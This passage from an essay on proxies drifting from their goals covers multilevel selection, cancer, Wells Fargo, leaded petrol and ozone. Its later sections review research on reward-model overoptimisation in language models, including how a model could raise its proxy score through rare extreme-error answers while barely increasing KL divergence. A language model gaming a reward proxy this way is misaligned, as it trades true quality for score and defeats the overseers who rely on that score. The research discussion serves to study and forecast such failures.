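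Import limits also matter. From 2008 a trade agreement let Mexican sugar in without duties or quotas, and average imports from Mexico rose from about 248,000 tonnes a year to more than 1.2 million. In 2014, after an American investigation into unfair pricing and subsidies, the two governments agreed on minimum prices and quantity limits. Average imports from Mexico then fell by 12% and prices rose, though GAO cautions that weather and demand also affect imports. The US International Trade Commission decides in such cases whether imports have injured American producers, and the law makes no provision for it to consider the cost to consumers.

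## Faster selection among parts than among wholes

Sugar growers have to organise and lobby to keep their advantage, but a cell with a mutation that makes it divide faster does not. It leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and the tissue fills with cells like it, whether or not that is good for the body. How far such selection can push a system from its goal depends on how quickly it works among the parts compared with the wholes.

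### What selection requires

*Cancer stem cells as 'units of selection'* (Greaves, 2012) applies to cancer the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Members of a population must differ in some trait (variation), those differences must correlate with differences in survival or reproduction (differential success), and offspring must resemble their parents in the trait (heredity). *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2025) adds that selection doesn't require competition for scarce resources, although scarcity makes it stronger.

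The conditions for selection can apply to cells in a tissue or, more loosely, to ways of selling in a bank, as well as to animals and genes. But they aren't met in a factory where the most productive workers are simply those with the newest machines. The factory has variation and differential success but no heredity, because hiring more people like those workers would not reproduce success that came from the machines.

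The replicator equation describes how selection changes the make-up of a population:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is type i's share of the population, fᵢ is its growth rate, f̄ is the population's average growth rate, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast xᵢ changes. A type gains share if it grows faster than average.

Now take a group with only two types. Cooperators bear a cost that helps their group, and cheats take the benefit without paying. (For cells, neither word implies an intention.) Let x be the cooperators' share and π the amount by which cheats outgrow them. The average growth rate is then higher than the cooperators' rate by (1 − x)π, so

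dx/dt = −x(1 − x)π

*Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (Cooney and Mori, 2021) uses this form and lets π vary with x. If π is 5% per round and half the group cooperates, the cooperators' share falls by about 1.25 percentage points a round. If 98% cooperate, it falls by only about a tenth of a point, because there are few cheats to multiply.

The equation contains only the difference between the two growth rates. If cheats halve everybody's growth, including their own, π may not change. Cheats with a steady advantage therefore take over inside a closed group, however badly the group does as a result.

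### Two groups of a hundred

The damage starts to count when there are several groups and the ones with fewer cheats grow faster. The geneticist George Price found a way to separate the two effects. In its two-level form, for groups that start at equal size, his equation is

W̄ × Δx̄ = Cov(W, x) + E(W × Δx)

For each group, x is the share of cooperators, Δx is the change in that share, and W is the growth factor, which is the group's size at the end of the period divided by its size at the start. W̄ is the average growth factor, and Δx̄ is the change in the cooperators' share of the whole population. E means an average over the groups. Cov(W, x), the covariance, is the average over the groups of the product of each group's deviations from the mean in W and x. It is positive when groups with a larger share of cooperators tend to grow more. The first term on the right is selection among groups,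 and the second is the change within them.

Suppose two groups have 100 members each. The first has 80 cooperators and grows by a factor of 1.4 per group generation, and the second has 20 and grows by a factor of 1.1. The first group is 0.15 above the average growth factor and 0.3 above the average share of cooperators, and the second is below both averages by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.045. Dividing by the average growth factor, 1.25, gives 0.036. If the share of cooperators within each group stayed the same, their overall share would rise by this amount, from 0.50 to 0.536.

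But suppose cheats gain 5% on cooperators inside each group in every inner round. After four rounds they have gained about 21.6%, and the cooperators' shares have fallen from 80% to 76.7% and from 20% to 17.1%. After five rounds the shares are 75.8% and 16.4%.

| Inner rounds per group generation | Effect of selection among groups | Effect of selection inside groups | Cooperators' overall share |
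|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.036 | 0 | 0.536 |
| Four | +0.036 | −0.031 | 0.505 |
| Five | +0.036 | −0.039 | 0.497 |

With four rounds, the cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall, because the group with more cooperators grows faster. With five rounds, their overall share falls too, even though the cheats' advantage per round and the groups' growth are the same. Cooperators break even when the cheats' total gain per group generation is exactly 25%, which takes about four and a half rounds at 5% per round.

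Even the four-round result doesn't last. If each group's growth factor is 1 plus half its share of cooperators (1.4 and 1.1 in the example) and the groups continue without mixing, the cooperators' overall share peaks at about 0.507 after two group generations and is below half after four. The group that started with more cooperators now holds most of the population, so selection between groups has less difference to act on, while cheats continue to spread inside that group. For cooperation to last, something has to keep producing groups that have very few cheats.

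### How strong selection among groups must be

Luo and Mattingly (2015), in *Scaling limits of a model for selection at two scales*, work out when cooperators survive in the long run. Their model has many large groups. Cooperators replicate at rate 1 and cheats at rate 1 + s, and each newborn replaces a random member of its group. Whole groups replicate too, at a rate that rises from w for a group of cheats to w(1 + r) for a group of cooperators, and each new group replaces a random existing one. The outcome depends on the ratio

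λ = wr/s

The numerator combines how often groups replicate (w) with how much cooperation helps them (r), and the denominator is the cheats' advantage inside a group.

Whether cooperators persist also depends on how many groups start out almost free of cheats. Suppose the share of groups within a small distance d of full cooperation is proportional to d^α. A larger α means fewer such groups, and α is 1 if every mix is equally common at the start. Luo and Mattingly prove that cooperators persist if λ is greater than α and vanish otherwise. When they persist, their average share settles at 1 − α/λ. If α is 1, that share is one half when λ is 2 and three quarters when λ is 4.

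The advantages in the earlier example give an s of 0.05 and an r of 0.5, so λ is ten times w. If the groups start out evenly spread, cooperation survives only if groups replicate at more than a tenth of the rate of their members. If nearly pure groups are rarer and α is 3, groups must replicate at more than three tenths of that rate.

Because the model has no mutation, it produces two extreme results. If any fixed fraction of groups starts with no cheats, those groups stay free of them and eventually take over, however weak selection among groups is. If no group starts above, say, 95% cooperation, cheats always win. The first result is too optimistic because real groups acquire new cheats.

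Cooney (2018), in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, lets success depend on a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which cheating always pays the individual but everyone does better if all cooperate. Cooney and Mori then derive a threshold that covers a much wider range of cases:

λ* = θπ(1)/(G(1) − G(0))

Cooperation survives if λ, the relative strength of selection among groups, exceeds λ*. θ plays the same role as α. The threshold λ* is high when π(1), a cheat's advantage in a group made up almost entirely of cooperators, is large, or when G(1), the replication rate of all-cooperator groups, is only slightly higher than G(0), the rate for all-cheat groups. What happens in groups with an even mix of cooperators and cheats doesn't affect the threshold.

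Selection among groups only begins to help at the threshold. At twice the threshold, the average group replicates at a rate halfway between those of an all-cheat and an all-cooperator group. Cooney also found cases where even unlimited selection among groups doesn't make the best mix the most common. In one, groups do best with 75% cooperators, but as selection among groups grows without limit, the most common groups settle at 50%. Their payoff gain over an all-cheat group is about 11% smaller than that of the best groups. Cooney and Mori call this the shadow of lower-level selection.

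### Cancer

Brutovský (2022) notes in *Scales of Cancer Evolution* that each level of selection has its own timescale. The difference is extreme between bodies and their cells. Hydra, a small freshwater animal, can live for several years, while the cells of its surface layers are replaced every few days. A human stem cell (one that keeps dividing and replenishes a tissue) that divides once a week would go through roughly 1,300 divisions in 25 years, about one human generation. Over that time, if nothing held it back, a mutant line with a 1% advantage per division would increase more than 400,000-fold relative to its neighbours.

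All the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg, so they start with almost no variation, but copying errors, sunlight and tobacco smoke soon cause mutations. Greaves estimates that a cancer has between tens and thousands of mutations, of which perhaps five to ten drive its growth. One mutant cell founds a clone, some of its descendants mutate again, and the fittest of those spread in turn. A malignant cancer takes from one to about 50 years to develop this way, and most tumours regress or never cause symptoms.

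Fast-growing clones don't always harm the body. Laplane and colleagues describe mutations in the gene *NOTCH1* that help cells spread across normal tissue in the oesophagus but may protect against cancer there. Non-malignant clones can also crowd out malignant ones. A clone's growth is a bad sign only if its mutation, or a later one it makes possible, damages the body.

Bodies limit this process in several ways. Genes called tumour suppressors stop a damaged cell from dividing or make it destroy itself. When the tumour suppressor *TP53* is intact, many mutations that would otherwise help a cell spread kill it instead. The layout of tissues also suppresses tumours, as the biologist John Cairns suggested in 1975. The lining of the gut, for example, is made up of small pockets called crypts, each with a few stem cells at its base. A mutant stem cell may take over its own crypt but has no obvious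 way into the next one, and the body sheds most of the lining's other cells within days.

But the crypts can also divide, and selection may then act among them. Laplane and colleagues propose that many tumours that keep the structure of their original tissue come from crypts or glands multiplying out of control. This would help explain why such tumours are less dangerous. A tumour contains far fewer glands than cells, so selection among glands has fewer units to act on and the tumour evolves more slowly.

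The epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed in the 1970s that these defences must differ between species. A person has about a thousand times as many cells as a mouse and lives some thirty times as long. If human and mouse cells turned cancerous equally easily, people should get far more cancer than mice, but their lifetime risks are broadly similar, a puzzle now known as Peto's paradox. Some surveys of zoo animals have since found somewhat more cancer in larger species, though the increase is much smaller than their cell numbers would suggest. The usual explanation is that selection among organisms has strengthened the defences of large, long-lived animals. Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, say that such species do seem to have additional genetic mechanisms against cancer. Elephants, for example, carry about 20 copies of *TP53*, while people have one. A mouse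 would gain little from the extra copies because a predator will probably kill it within a year.

This also explains why the defences weaken late in life, when selection on organisms has little effect. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) describes bodies as suppressing cheating cells only as strongly and for as long as needed to reach reproductive age.

Laplane and colleagues warn against concluding that selection does not act on cancer. They point out that older people's care for their descendants keeps some selection going late in life, and that some cancers come early. At American rates for 2017–2019, 5.9% of women and 3.5% of men develop cancer before 50. Cancer may be mainly a disease of old age because selection removed people who were prone to get it young, while late cancers were only weakly selected against.

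### Do cells in a body evolve?

Some philosophers and biologists doubt that cells in a body form a Darwinian population, one that can evolve by natural selection. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued that body cells can't be effective units of selection in species like ours, because any advantage they gain disappears when the body dies. Greaves finds this needlessly restrictive. Selection doesn't depend on future outcomes, so it can act on a clone of cells that will eventually die. A few clones have outlived their hosts. HeLa cells, from a woman who died in 1951, still grow in laboratories, and a venereal tumour in dogs spreads from one animal to another.

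Greaves restricts the claim to cancer stem cells, which can renew themselves over many divisions and so pass their traits on long enough for selection to act on them. Most cells in a tumour divide a few times and then stop, so a helpful mutation in one of them does not spread far.

Another objection is that some differences between cancer cells aren't reliably inherited. Brutovský recounts an experiment in which researchers sorted breast cancer cells into three types and grew each type separately. Each population soon returned to the original mix of all three, faster than differences in growth could explain, so the cells must have been switching type. A cell that survives a drug by switching may have offspring that switch back. Bertolaso and Dieli add that researchers have found it hard to show natural selection acting on cancerous features in cells that aren't yet cancerous, and that changes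 in the surrounding tissue may start some cancers without any new mutation. But they accept the evidence that cancer-related mutations spread by selection in normal tissue. That evidence, like the *NOTCH1* clones, is also hard to reconcile with Brutovský's view that normal body cells don't evolve.

Much of the disagreement is about which period to consider. Lewontin's conditions hold well enough within one lifetime for mutations that stem cells pass on, but the effects of this selection don't accumulate over many lifetimes, because a child starts from a single cell and does not inherit its parent's tumour. Laplane and colleagues therefore say that cancer isn't multilevel selection in Price's strict sense, which requires the effects of selection at both levels to reach the next generation. For the same reason, Luo and Mattingly's thresholds don't apply directly to cancer. They describe groups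 that pass on their mix of members, whereas a body clears out nearly all its cheats once a generation and has to hold off new ones only until it has reproduced.

### Pathogens that reach a dead end

Viruses and bacteria also evolve faster inside a host than between hosts. *Epidemic spreading under mutually independent intra- and inter-host pathogen evolution* (2021) scores each strain separately on how fast it replicates within a host and how well it spreads to other hosts. A strain that replicates fast will dominate in a patient, but if it makes the patient too ill to meet anyone, other strains may outcompete it in the wider population. Cooney mentions that this balance may explain why myxomatosis, a viral disease of rabbits, became less deadly in Australia.

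In those cases selection between hosts can act directly on the strain, because the strain is passed on. In 1994 the biologists Bruce Levin and James Bull described a more extreme possibility, short-sighted evolution. Some bacteria that cause meningitis normally live in the nose and throat and spread from there. If a variant gets into the fluid around the brain, it can multiply with little competition, but it may kill the patient and has no route to another host. Levin and Bull also suggested polio and AIDS as possible examples.

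These variants don't spread between hosts, so selection between hosts acts only on the ordinary throat strain. That selection is weak if the fatal variant is rare, because a strain that kills one carrier in 10,000 loses almost none of its opportunities to spread.

### Promotion inside a firm

Firms promote and dismiss staff within months, but a badly run firm can take years to fail. If people who game a measure get promoted, train their juniors and hire people like themselves, Lewontin's conditions roughly hold. Suppose 10% of a firm's managers inflate their figures, and that this gives them a 5% edge in each half-yearly round of promotions. After ten years, or 20 rounds, about 23% of managers would be inflating their figures, even if nobody changed their behaviour.

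Wells Fargo, whose managers had to meet daily sales figures, partly fits this explanation. The Justice Department's 2020 settlement with the bank covered false accounts and other sales abuses from 2002 to 2016, so the practice lasted through many rounds of appraisal and promotion. But selection wasn't the only cause. A target can change how employees behave as well as which employees stay and get promoted. Even without selection, an employee who had never opened a false account might open one to keep their job. The number of false accounts isn't enough to determine how much each effect contributed.

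John and colleagues' claim that market selection limits such drift looks weak here. Wells Fargo made a profit of about $22 billion in 2016, the year of the $185 million in penalties. The 2020 settlement cost another $3 billion. Government bodies rather than competitors imposed these losses, and the bank survived them. One case can't show that markets never limit drift, since a smaller bank might have failed, and banks that failed early for similar reasons would have attracted less attention.

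Price's equation suggests that market selection should work only when firms differ and their traits are passed on. If every bank in a country pays its staff for sales in the same way, customers have no better bank to move to, and the equation's covariance term is close to zero. Firms don't reproduce, so their practices spread when other firms copy them, and a rival is more likely to copy whatever raises a bank's sales figures than the internal checks that keep those figures accurate.

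Unlike most cells, people can also leave. Aktipis simulated players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that cooperators who moved away after a partner cheated them did better than all the other strategies in the simulation, including the well-known strategy of copying the partner's last move. Moving away brought cooperators together. This is encouraging for an economy, because honest staff can gather in honest firms. Their departure speeds up the drift in the firms they leave, though it may also lead the market to notice sooner.

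### Policing

A whole doesn't have to outpace its parts if it can suppress the ones that gain at the whole's expense. In honeybee colonies, a few workers develop ovaries and lay eggs, but other workers attack them and eat their eggs. In 2019, Arvid Ågren, Nicholas Davies and Kevin Foster reviewed cooperation at every level from genes to societies and concluded that this kind of enforcement is very common and often essential.

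In the equations, policing lowers π. In the example of two groups of a hundred, cooperators would keep their overall share as long as cheats gained no more than 25% in each group generation. If policing cut the cheats' advantage from 5% to 1% a round, their total gain would stay within that limit for 22 rounds instead of four.

A gene can limit cheating without enforcement by other cells if it links a cell's contribution to the group with something the cell needs for itself, so that a mutation that removes one also removes the other. Bentley, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups*, simulated groups of up to 200 cells, each descended from a single cooperator. Each division had a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling a given trait. Without any link, cheats made up a quarter of the group by about day 25. When half of the relevant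 mutations affected both traits, cheats took until about day 40 to reach a quarter, and with a complete link they didn't reach it within the 50 days shown.

In an earlier model, such links did little for cooperation because they evolved only where close relatedness already protected it. Bentley and colleagues reply that this model ended each group too soon. A group that starts from one cell has no cheats at first, so the link becomes useful only after cheats have had time to appear. In their model, links evolve readily once groups live that long.

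Policing is a limited answer because it depends on the slower selection among wholes that it is supposed to replace. In nature, it evolves because groups without it do worse. It is only as durable as that selection made it, and it can lapse when circumstances change. When a *Formica* ant colony loses its queen, for instance, more workers start to reproduce, although this may be the colony's best remaining option. A colony can also miss unfamiliar kinds of cheat. In the queenless Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, one lineage of large workers lays eggs and does little else.

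People can design policing without waiting for rival firms to fail, and Aktipis lists institutions, norms and conscience among the human checks on cheating. But designed policing has to find the cheats and deal with whatever favours them. Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees over roughly five years for improper sales practices, while continuing to reward the sales figures that cheating produced. It ended its sales goals for branch staff only in late 2016, after the scandal broke.

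### When chance weakens selection among parts

A less obvious reply is that in a small group, a slight advantage makes almost no difference to who ends up with descendants, because luck matters more. Suppose one mutant in a group of 100 cells replicates 0.1% faster than the rest. Under the replacement rule that Luo and Mattingly use within groups, its line has about a 1.05% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a mutant with no advantage. In a group of 100,000 cells, the same advantage makes a takeover about a hundred times as likely as it would be without it. As a rule of thumb, selection has little effect on differences smaller than one divided by the size of the population.

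Chance can therefore protect a trait that harms its bearer a little now and helps the group a lot later. If the harm is too small for selection within the group to act on, the trait can survive until the benefit arrives. Suppose one type of desert plant germinates all its seeds every year, so it triples in a good year and dies out in a drought. A second type keeps half its seeds dormant, so it doubles in a good year and halves in a drought. If one year in ten is dry, the first type has the higher average growth factor, 2.7 against 1.85, but the first drought eliminates it. The second type wins in the long run if it survives until that drought. But after nine good years, the ratio of the first type to the second has grown 38-fold, so in a small, crowded population the second type may already be gone. Weaker selection in the good years would make it more likely to survive.

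The same reasoning could explain how groups become individuals. When cheating benefits a member too little for selection to act on, a lineage can lose the ability to cheat with almost no disadvantage. If its groups then last longer, selection among groups can favour members that shut out strangers, suppress new cheats and reproduce only together. The group is then a unit of selection, and its members are something like its genome. Some conflict remains, because suppressing every slightly harmful variant would do more harm than good, and a few of those variants may later prove useful.

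All of this requires the gain to the part to be too small to matter within its group, and the harm to the whole to be large enough to matter among the wholes. Having many small groups makes that likely, which may be another advantage of dividing the gut into crypts with a few stem cells each. But the mutations that drive cancer often give a cell a large advantage, and chance offers little protection against those mutations.

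Chance also weakens selection more when there are fewer competitors, and there are usually fewer wholes than parts. In an industry of 20 banks, luck would mostly outweigh a difference of less than about 5% in a bank's chance of survival. A bonus scheme that reduced each bank's chance of survival by less than that could last indefinitely, even if the banks competed vigorously.

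## Whether the four conditions predict failure

The four conditions explain a proxy's failure afterward more easily than they predict it. The harm from cigarettes came late, the harm from Volkswagen's diesels was hidden, and the cost of American sugar policy is spread across many people. With a useful forecast, a principal would know on the day it adopts a proxy whether the proxy is likely to drift from the goal, or at least how long the trouble would last.

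### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Leaded petrol is useful to compare with CFCs, the best-known chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because the same General Motors chemist, Thomas Midgley, helped develop both. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In 1928 his team developed CFCs as refrigerants. They replaced gases that could poison people or catch fire, and they passed the obvious safety tests. Companies profited from selling both products, although both harmed people who never bought them.

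Lead's danger to workers appeared almost at once. Five men died in 1924 after handling the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General still found no good reason for a ban, and for decades the industry paid for most of the research on lead and health. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as people naturally would. The United States began to cut lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet new exhaust limits. The country banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

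The warning about CFCs came from theory. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would reach the upper atmosphere, break up and destroy ozone, though nobody had yet observed any loss. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, and UNEP, the UN's environment programme, lists skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage among the risks of ozone loss. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set up a framework for research and observation, according to WMO, the World Meteorological Organization. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that year. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs, on 16 September 1987, and WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* notes that every country has since ratified it.

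The treaty couldn't prevent harm from chemicals already released, because they stay in the air for decades. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports that scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

Ozone also shows that damage stays visible only while someone keeps measuring it. The 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles, the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes this to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track. Only a long series of measurements can separate the effect of weather from the long-term trend, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. The treaty's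 limits also leave out chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that rising emissions of these feedstocks, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

### Eight cases

In the table, a cost counts as diffuse if each person affected bears only a small loss or a small added risk. Correction means the peak in American consumption per adult for cigarettes, and the American ban for leaded petrol.

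| Case | Hidden | Late | Diffuse | Fast selection among parts | Start to good evidence | Evidence to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi rat bounty | Partly | No | Partly | No | 3 months | Soon after |
| Heart drugs | Yes | No | Partly | No | 4 years | At once, in the trial |
| Volkswagen | Yes | No | Yes | No | About 5 years | 16 months |
| Wells Fargo | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | About 9 years, inside the bank | About 5 years |
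| Cigarettes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Several decades | 13 years |
| American sugar support | No | No | Yes | No | Little or none | Over 30 years, and still running |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 year for workers, about 40 for the public | About 30 years |
| Ozone layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Over 40 years | 13 years |

None of the conditions is necessary for decoupling. The Hanoi bounty failed within months, although its harm was neither late nor especially well hidden. People can also correct a harm that is late, hidden and diffuse, since the ozone treaty came only 13 years after the first warning. But the ozone case fits the claim that such a harm can grow for a long time first, because companies had been selling CFCs for more than 40 years before that warning.

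That suggests a more modest claim, that the conditions predict how long and how far a proxy drifts before correction better than they predict whether it starts to drift. The difference matters because a longer delay can add more harm than stronger pressure. Suppose the yearly harm from a proxy grows by a fixed amount h each year. After T years, the total harm is ½hT². Doubling h doubles the total, but doubling T quadruples it.

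This proposal fits the time it took to get good evidence of harm fairly well. Good evidence took decades in the three cases where harm came late, leaving aside lead's effects on workers, and at most about nine years in the others. This is partly true by definition, because nobody can measure a harm before it happens, though Molina and Rowland predicted one. The proposal fits the time from evidence to correction less well, since cases with diffuse costs took anywhere from 16 months to more than 30 years to correct. How long a proxy drifts also differs from how far it drifts. Sugar support has lasted for decades without steadily growing more generous, whereas Volkswagen's cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit within a few years.

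Leaded petrol and ozone have the same scores, yet once there was good evidence of harm to the public, correction took more than twice as long for lead. One possible explanation, also devised after the outcomes were known, is that independent scientists studied the ozone layer, and DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, supported international limits in 1986, when it had some prospect of selling substitutes.

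Scoring has a similar weakness, because anyone who scores Volkswagen's harm as hidden already knows that regulators missed it for years. If "hidden" just means that nobody noticed for a long time, the score can't help predict how long a harm will go unnoticed. A fair score would use only facts available in 2009, for example that regulators tested cars in the laboratory and nobody routinely tested them on the road.

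The eight cases offer almost no evidence about fast selection among parts, because only Wells Fargo involves it, and only to a degree. Cancer gives a better test. Peto's paradox shows that a forecast of cancer rates from cell numbers and lifespan alone would fail, because large, long-lived animals have stronger defences. Human principals may likewise guard most carefully against the risks they expect. If so, failures can be no more common under a dangerous condition than under a harmless one.

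### Cases that nobody collected

Known cases are a poor sample because people collected them for having failed. John and colleagues list 24 examples from government, business, biology and other fields and record who claimed that each proxy had failed, but they include no proxies that worked.

Studying only failed proxies can't show whether late harm predicts failure, because that also depends on how common late harm is among proxies that haven't failed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proxies in use have failed, and the harm came late in 80 of those 100. If 400 of the 1,000 have late harm, then 20% of those failed, against about 3% of the rest, and late harm is a strong warning sign. If 800 have late harm, the failure rate is 10% in both groups, and late harm doesn't help predict failure.

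A high share of late harm is quite likely, because principals turn to proxies when the goal is slow or hard to see. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that a proxy used in an ongoing competition must be ready in time, so it can't include long-term outcomes. For example, journal editors would like to know whether a result will hold up when others repeat the study, but they have to accept or reject the paper before anyone can find out. Convenience has a similar effect. *Building less-flawed metrics* argues that the h-index, which scores scientists by how often others cite their papers, was shaped largely by what data was available. A principal who could see the goal quickly and cheaply would usually reward the goal itself. Delay and proxies would therefore occur together even if delay did no harm.

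Collections also miss failures that were fixed quickly and failures that nobody has discovered. A manager who drops a bad bonus scheme after a week, for example, leaves little for a historian to find. Leaving out the quick failures makes lasting trouble look more typical than it is, while leaving out the undiscovered ones makes it look less typical.

### Strength of optimisation

A rival predictor of failure is how hard the principal optimises the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the goal. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels to serve as proxies, and then optimised answers for the proxies' scores. In one method,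 best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

The team measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

The gain rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25 (invented values), picking from about 150 answers would give the largest gain, and picking from about 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer. For reinforcement learning, the team found R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

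This was a real forecast, since Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data on up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Gao and colleagues came close, but they needed gold scores from weaker optimisation to estimate α and β, so a principal who can't see the goal can't fit the curve. KL divergence also isn't a common scale of effort, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n did for a similar gain.

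Later work has extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of human comparisons, C, behind the proxy. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the gain can't exceed

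σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pC)})

K is the limit on KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because C comparisons involve at most 2C different answers, of which about 2pC are relevant. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average, so the data can't support a larger gain. Raising K well beyond log(pC) brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation.

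In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of log C, where C is the number of comparisons, although log C itself fitted almost as well. If the gain were proportional to the square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people, as Gao's team had, so the relationship remains untested on human preferences.

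Marklund and colleagues similarly conclude that, under their assumptions, a fixed objective for a very capable system would be safe only if its designers supplied an impractically large amount of information about what they want. In both accounts, the strength of optimisation predicts failure only relative to how much the proxy captures about the goal.

### The tail of the error

Gao and colleagues point out that independent bell-curve noise can't explain the downturn, since the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy. Heavy-tailed errors are one possible explanation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy M as the goal G plus an error X. Suppose X is independent of G, has a heavy tail, and produces extreme values sufficiently more often than G does. They prove that as the cutoff t rises,

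E[G | M ≥ t] → E[G]

So under the strongest selection, the goal's expected value is the same as with no selection. If the error's tail instead falls off faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's expected value rises without limit as selection gets stronger.

A penalty on KL divergence doesn't necessarily prevent the bad result. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t³ for any t above 1. A model could learn to give answers with errors above 10,000 once in a thousand answers instead of once in a trillion. The average proxy score would rise by about 15, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.02, because 999 answers in 1,000 would be the same as before. If scores followed a bell curve, that much divergence could raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

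Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched directly for text with very high scores. Producing the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of more than 13, so it wasn't worthwhile. They couldn't search every possible text, so rarer extremes may exist.

If the proxy's errors were independent of the goal, their light tails should have prevented overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that they aren't independent, and that this explains the decline Gao's team saw. Suppose the goal follows a standard bell curve. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, but for answers within one standard deviation of average it has bell-curve errors twice as wide as the goal's curve. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of the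 goal. Yet the answers with the highest proxy scores are almost all middling ones with large positive errors, so the goal ends up no more than one standard deviation above average, however strong the selection is.

Dependence between the error and the goal can even reverse the effect of the error's tail. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster. Doubling the cutoff cuts the expected goal to a quarter of its value when b is 3, and to a sixteenth when b is 5. So the error's tail is a good predictor only if the principal also knows how the error relates to the goal, and most principals know neither the tail nor the relationship.

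### Tangled causes

John and colleagues suggest that unstable relations between causes in a complex system may give the error heavier tails. If so, causal complexity would help predict the shape of the error.

Complexity in general seems a poor predictor of failure, though. Hanoi's bounty on rat tails was simple, and it still failed. The human body is enormously complex, yet lower blood pressure is a good sign that a drug will prevent strokes. It matters more directly whether there is an easy way to raise the proxy without serving the goal. A principal can look for one before the scheme starts, for instance by paying outsiders to propose ways of cheating. Anyone who asked how to deliver a rat's tail without killing the rat would have quickly found Hanoi's problem. Such a search would help less with CFCs, where nobody was trying to cheat.

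### What a proper test would need

A proper test would start with proxies when they were adopted, before anyone knew which would fail. Researchers might take every performance target that a government introduced in a given year, or every surrogate endpoint that a drug regulator accepted. Raters who didn't know the outcomes would score each proxy on the four conditions, using documents written at the time. They would also score it on rival explanations for failure, including the size of the reward and the number of easy ways to cheat.

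The researchers would then have to measure the goal itself for every proxy, including those that nobody suspected, because waiting for complaints would miss the hidden failures. They should record the time to decoupling separately from the time to correction, and count uncorrected proxies as unfinished cases instead of dropping them.

Eight cases are far too few to test whether the four conditions predict failure. If 40% of proxies with late harm failed, against 20% of the others, detecting the difference would take about 84 proxies in each group, by the rule 16p(1 − p)/d², where p is the average of the two failure rates and d is the difference between them. Testing all four conditions and their combinations would take many more proxies, and those with slow harm would have to be followed for decades.

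Even a large sample couldn't fully separate delay from whatever else makes a goal hard to measure, so experiments would help. A company could randomly assign managers to receive customers' complaints either monthly or yearly. Reward models allow faster trials because the experimenter always has access to the gold score. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data, model size and optimisation strength. Researchers could use the same set-up to delay the gold score, or hide part of it, from whoever decides when to stop, and measure how far optimisation continues past the gold score's peak.

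## Delay in the feedback that trains AI models

Trial and error works only if a score follows each attempt fairly soon. In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argued that machine learning will therefore help much more with goals that are easy to measure over short periods than with other goals. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error can't teach someone how to help Bob decide whether Alice's victory would lead to the kind of society he wants, because the answer may take years to appear. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to make people feel certain than to make them well informed.

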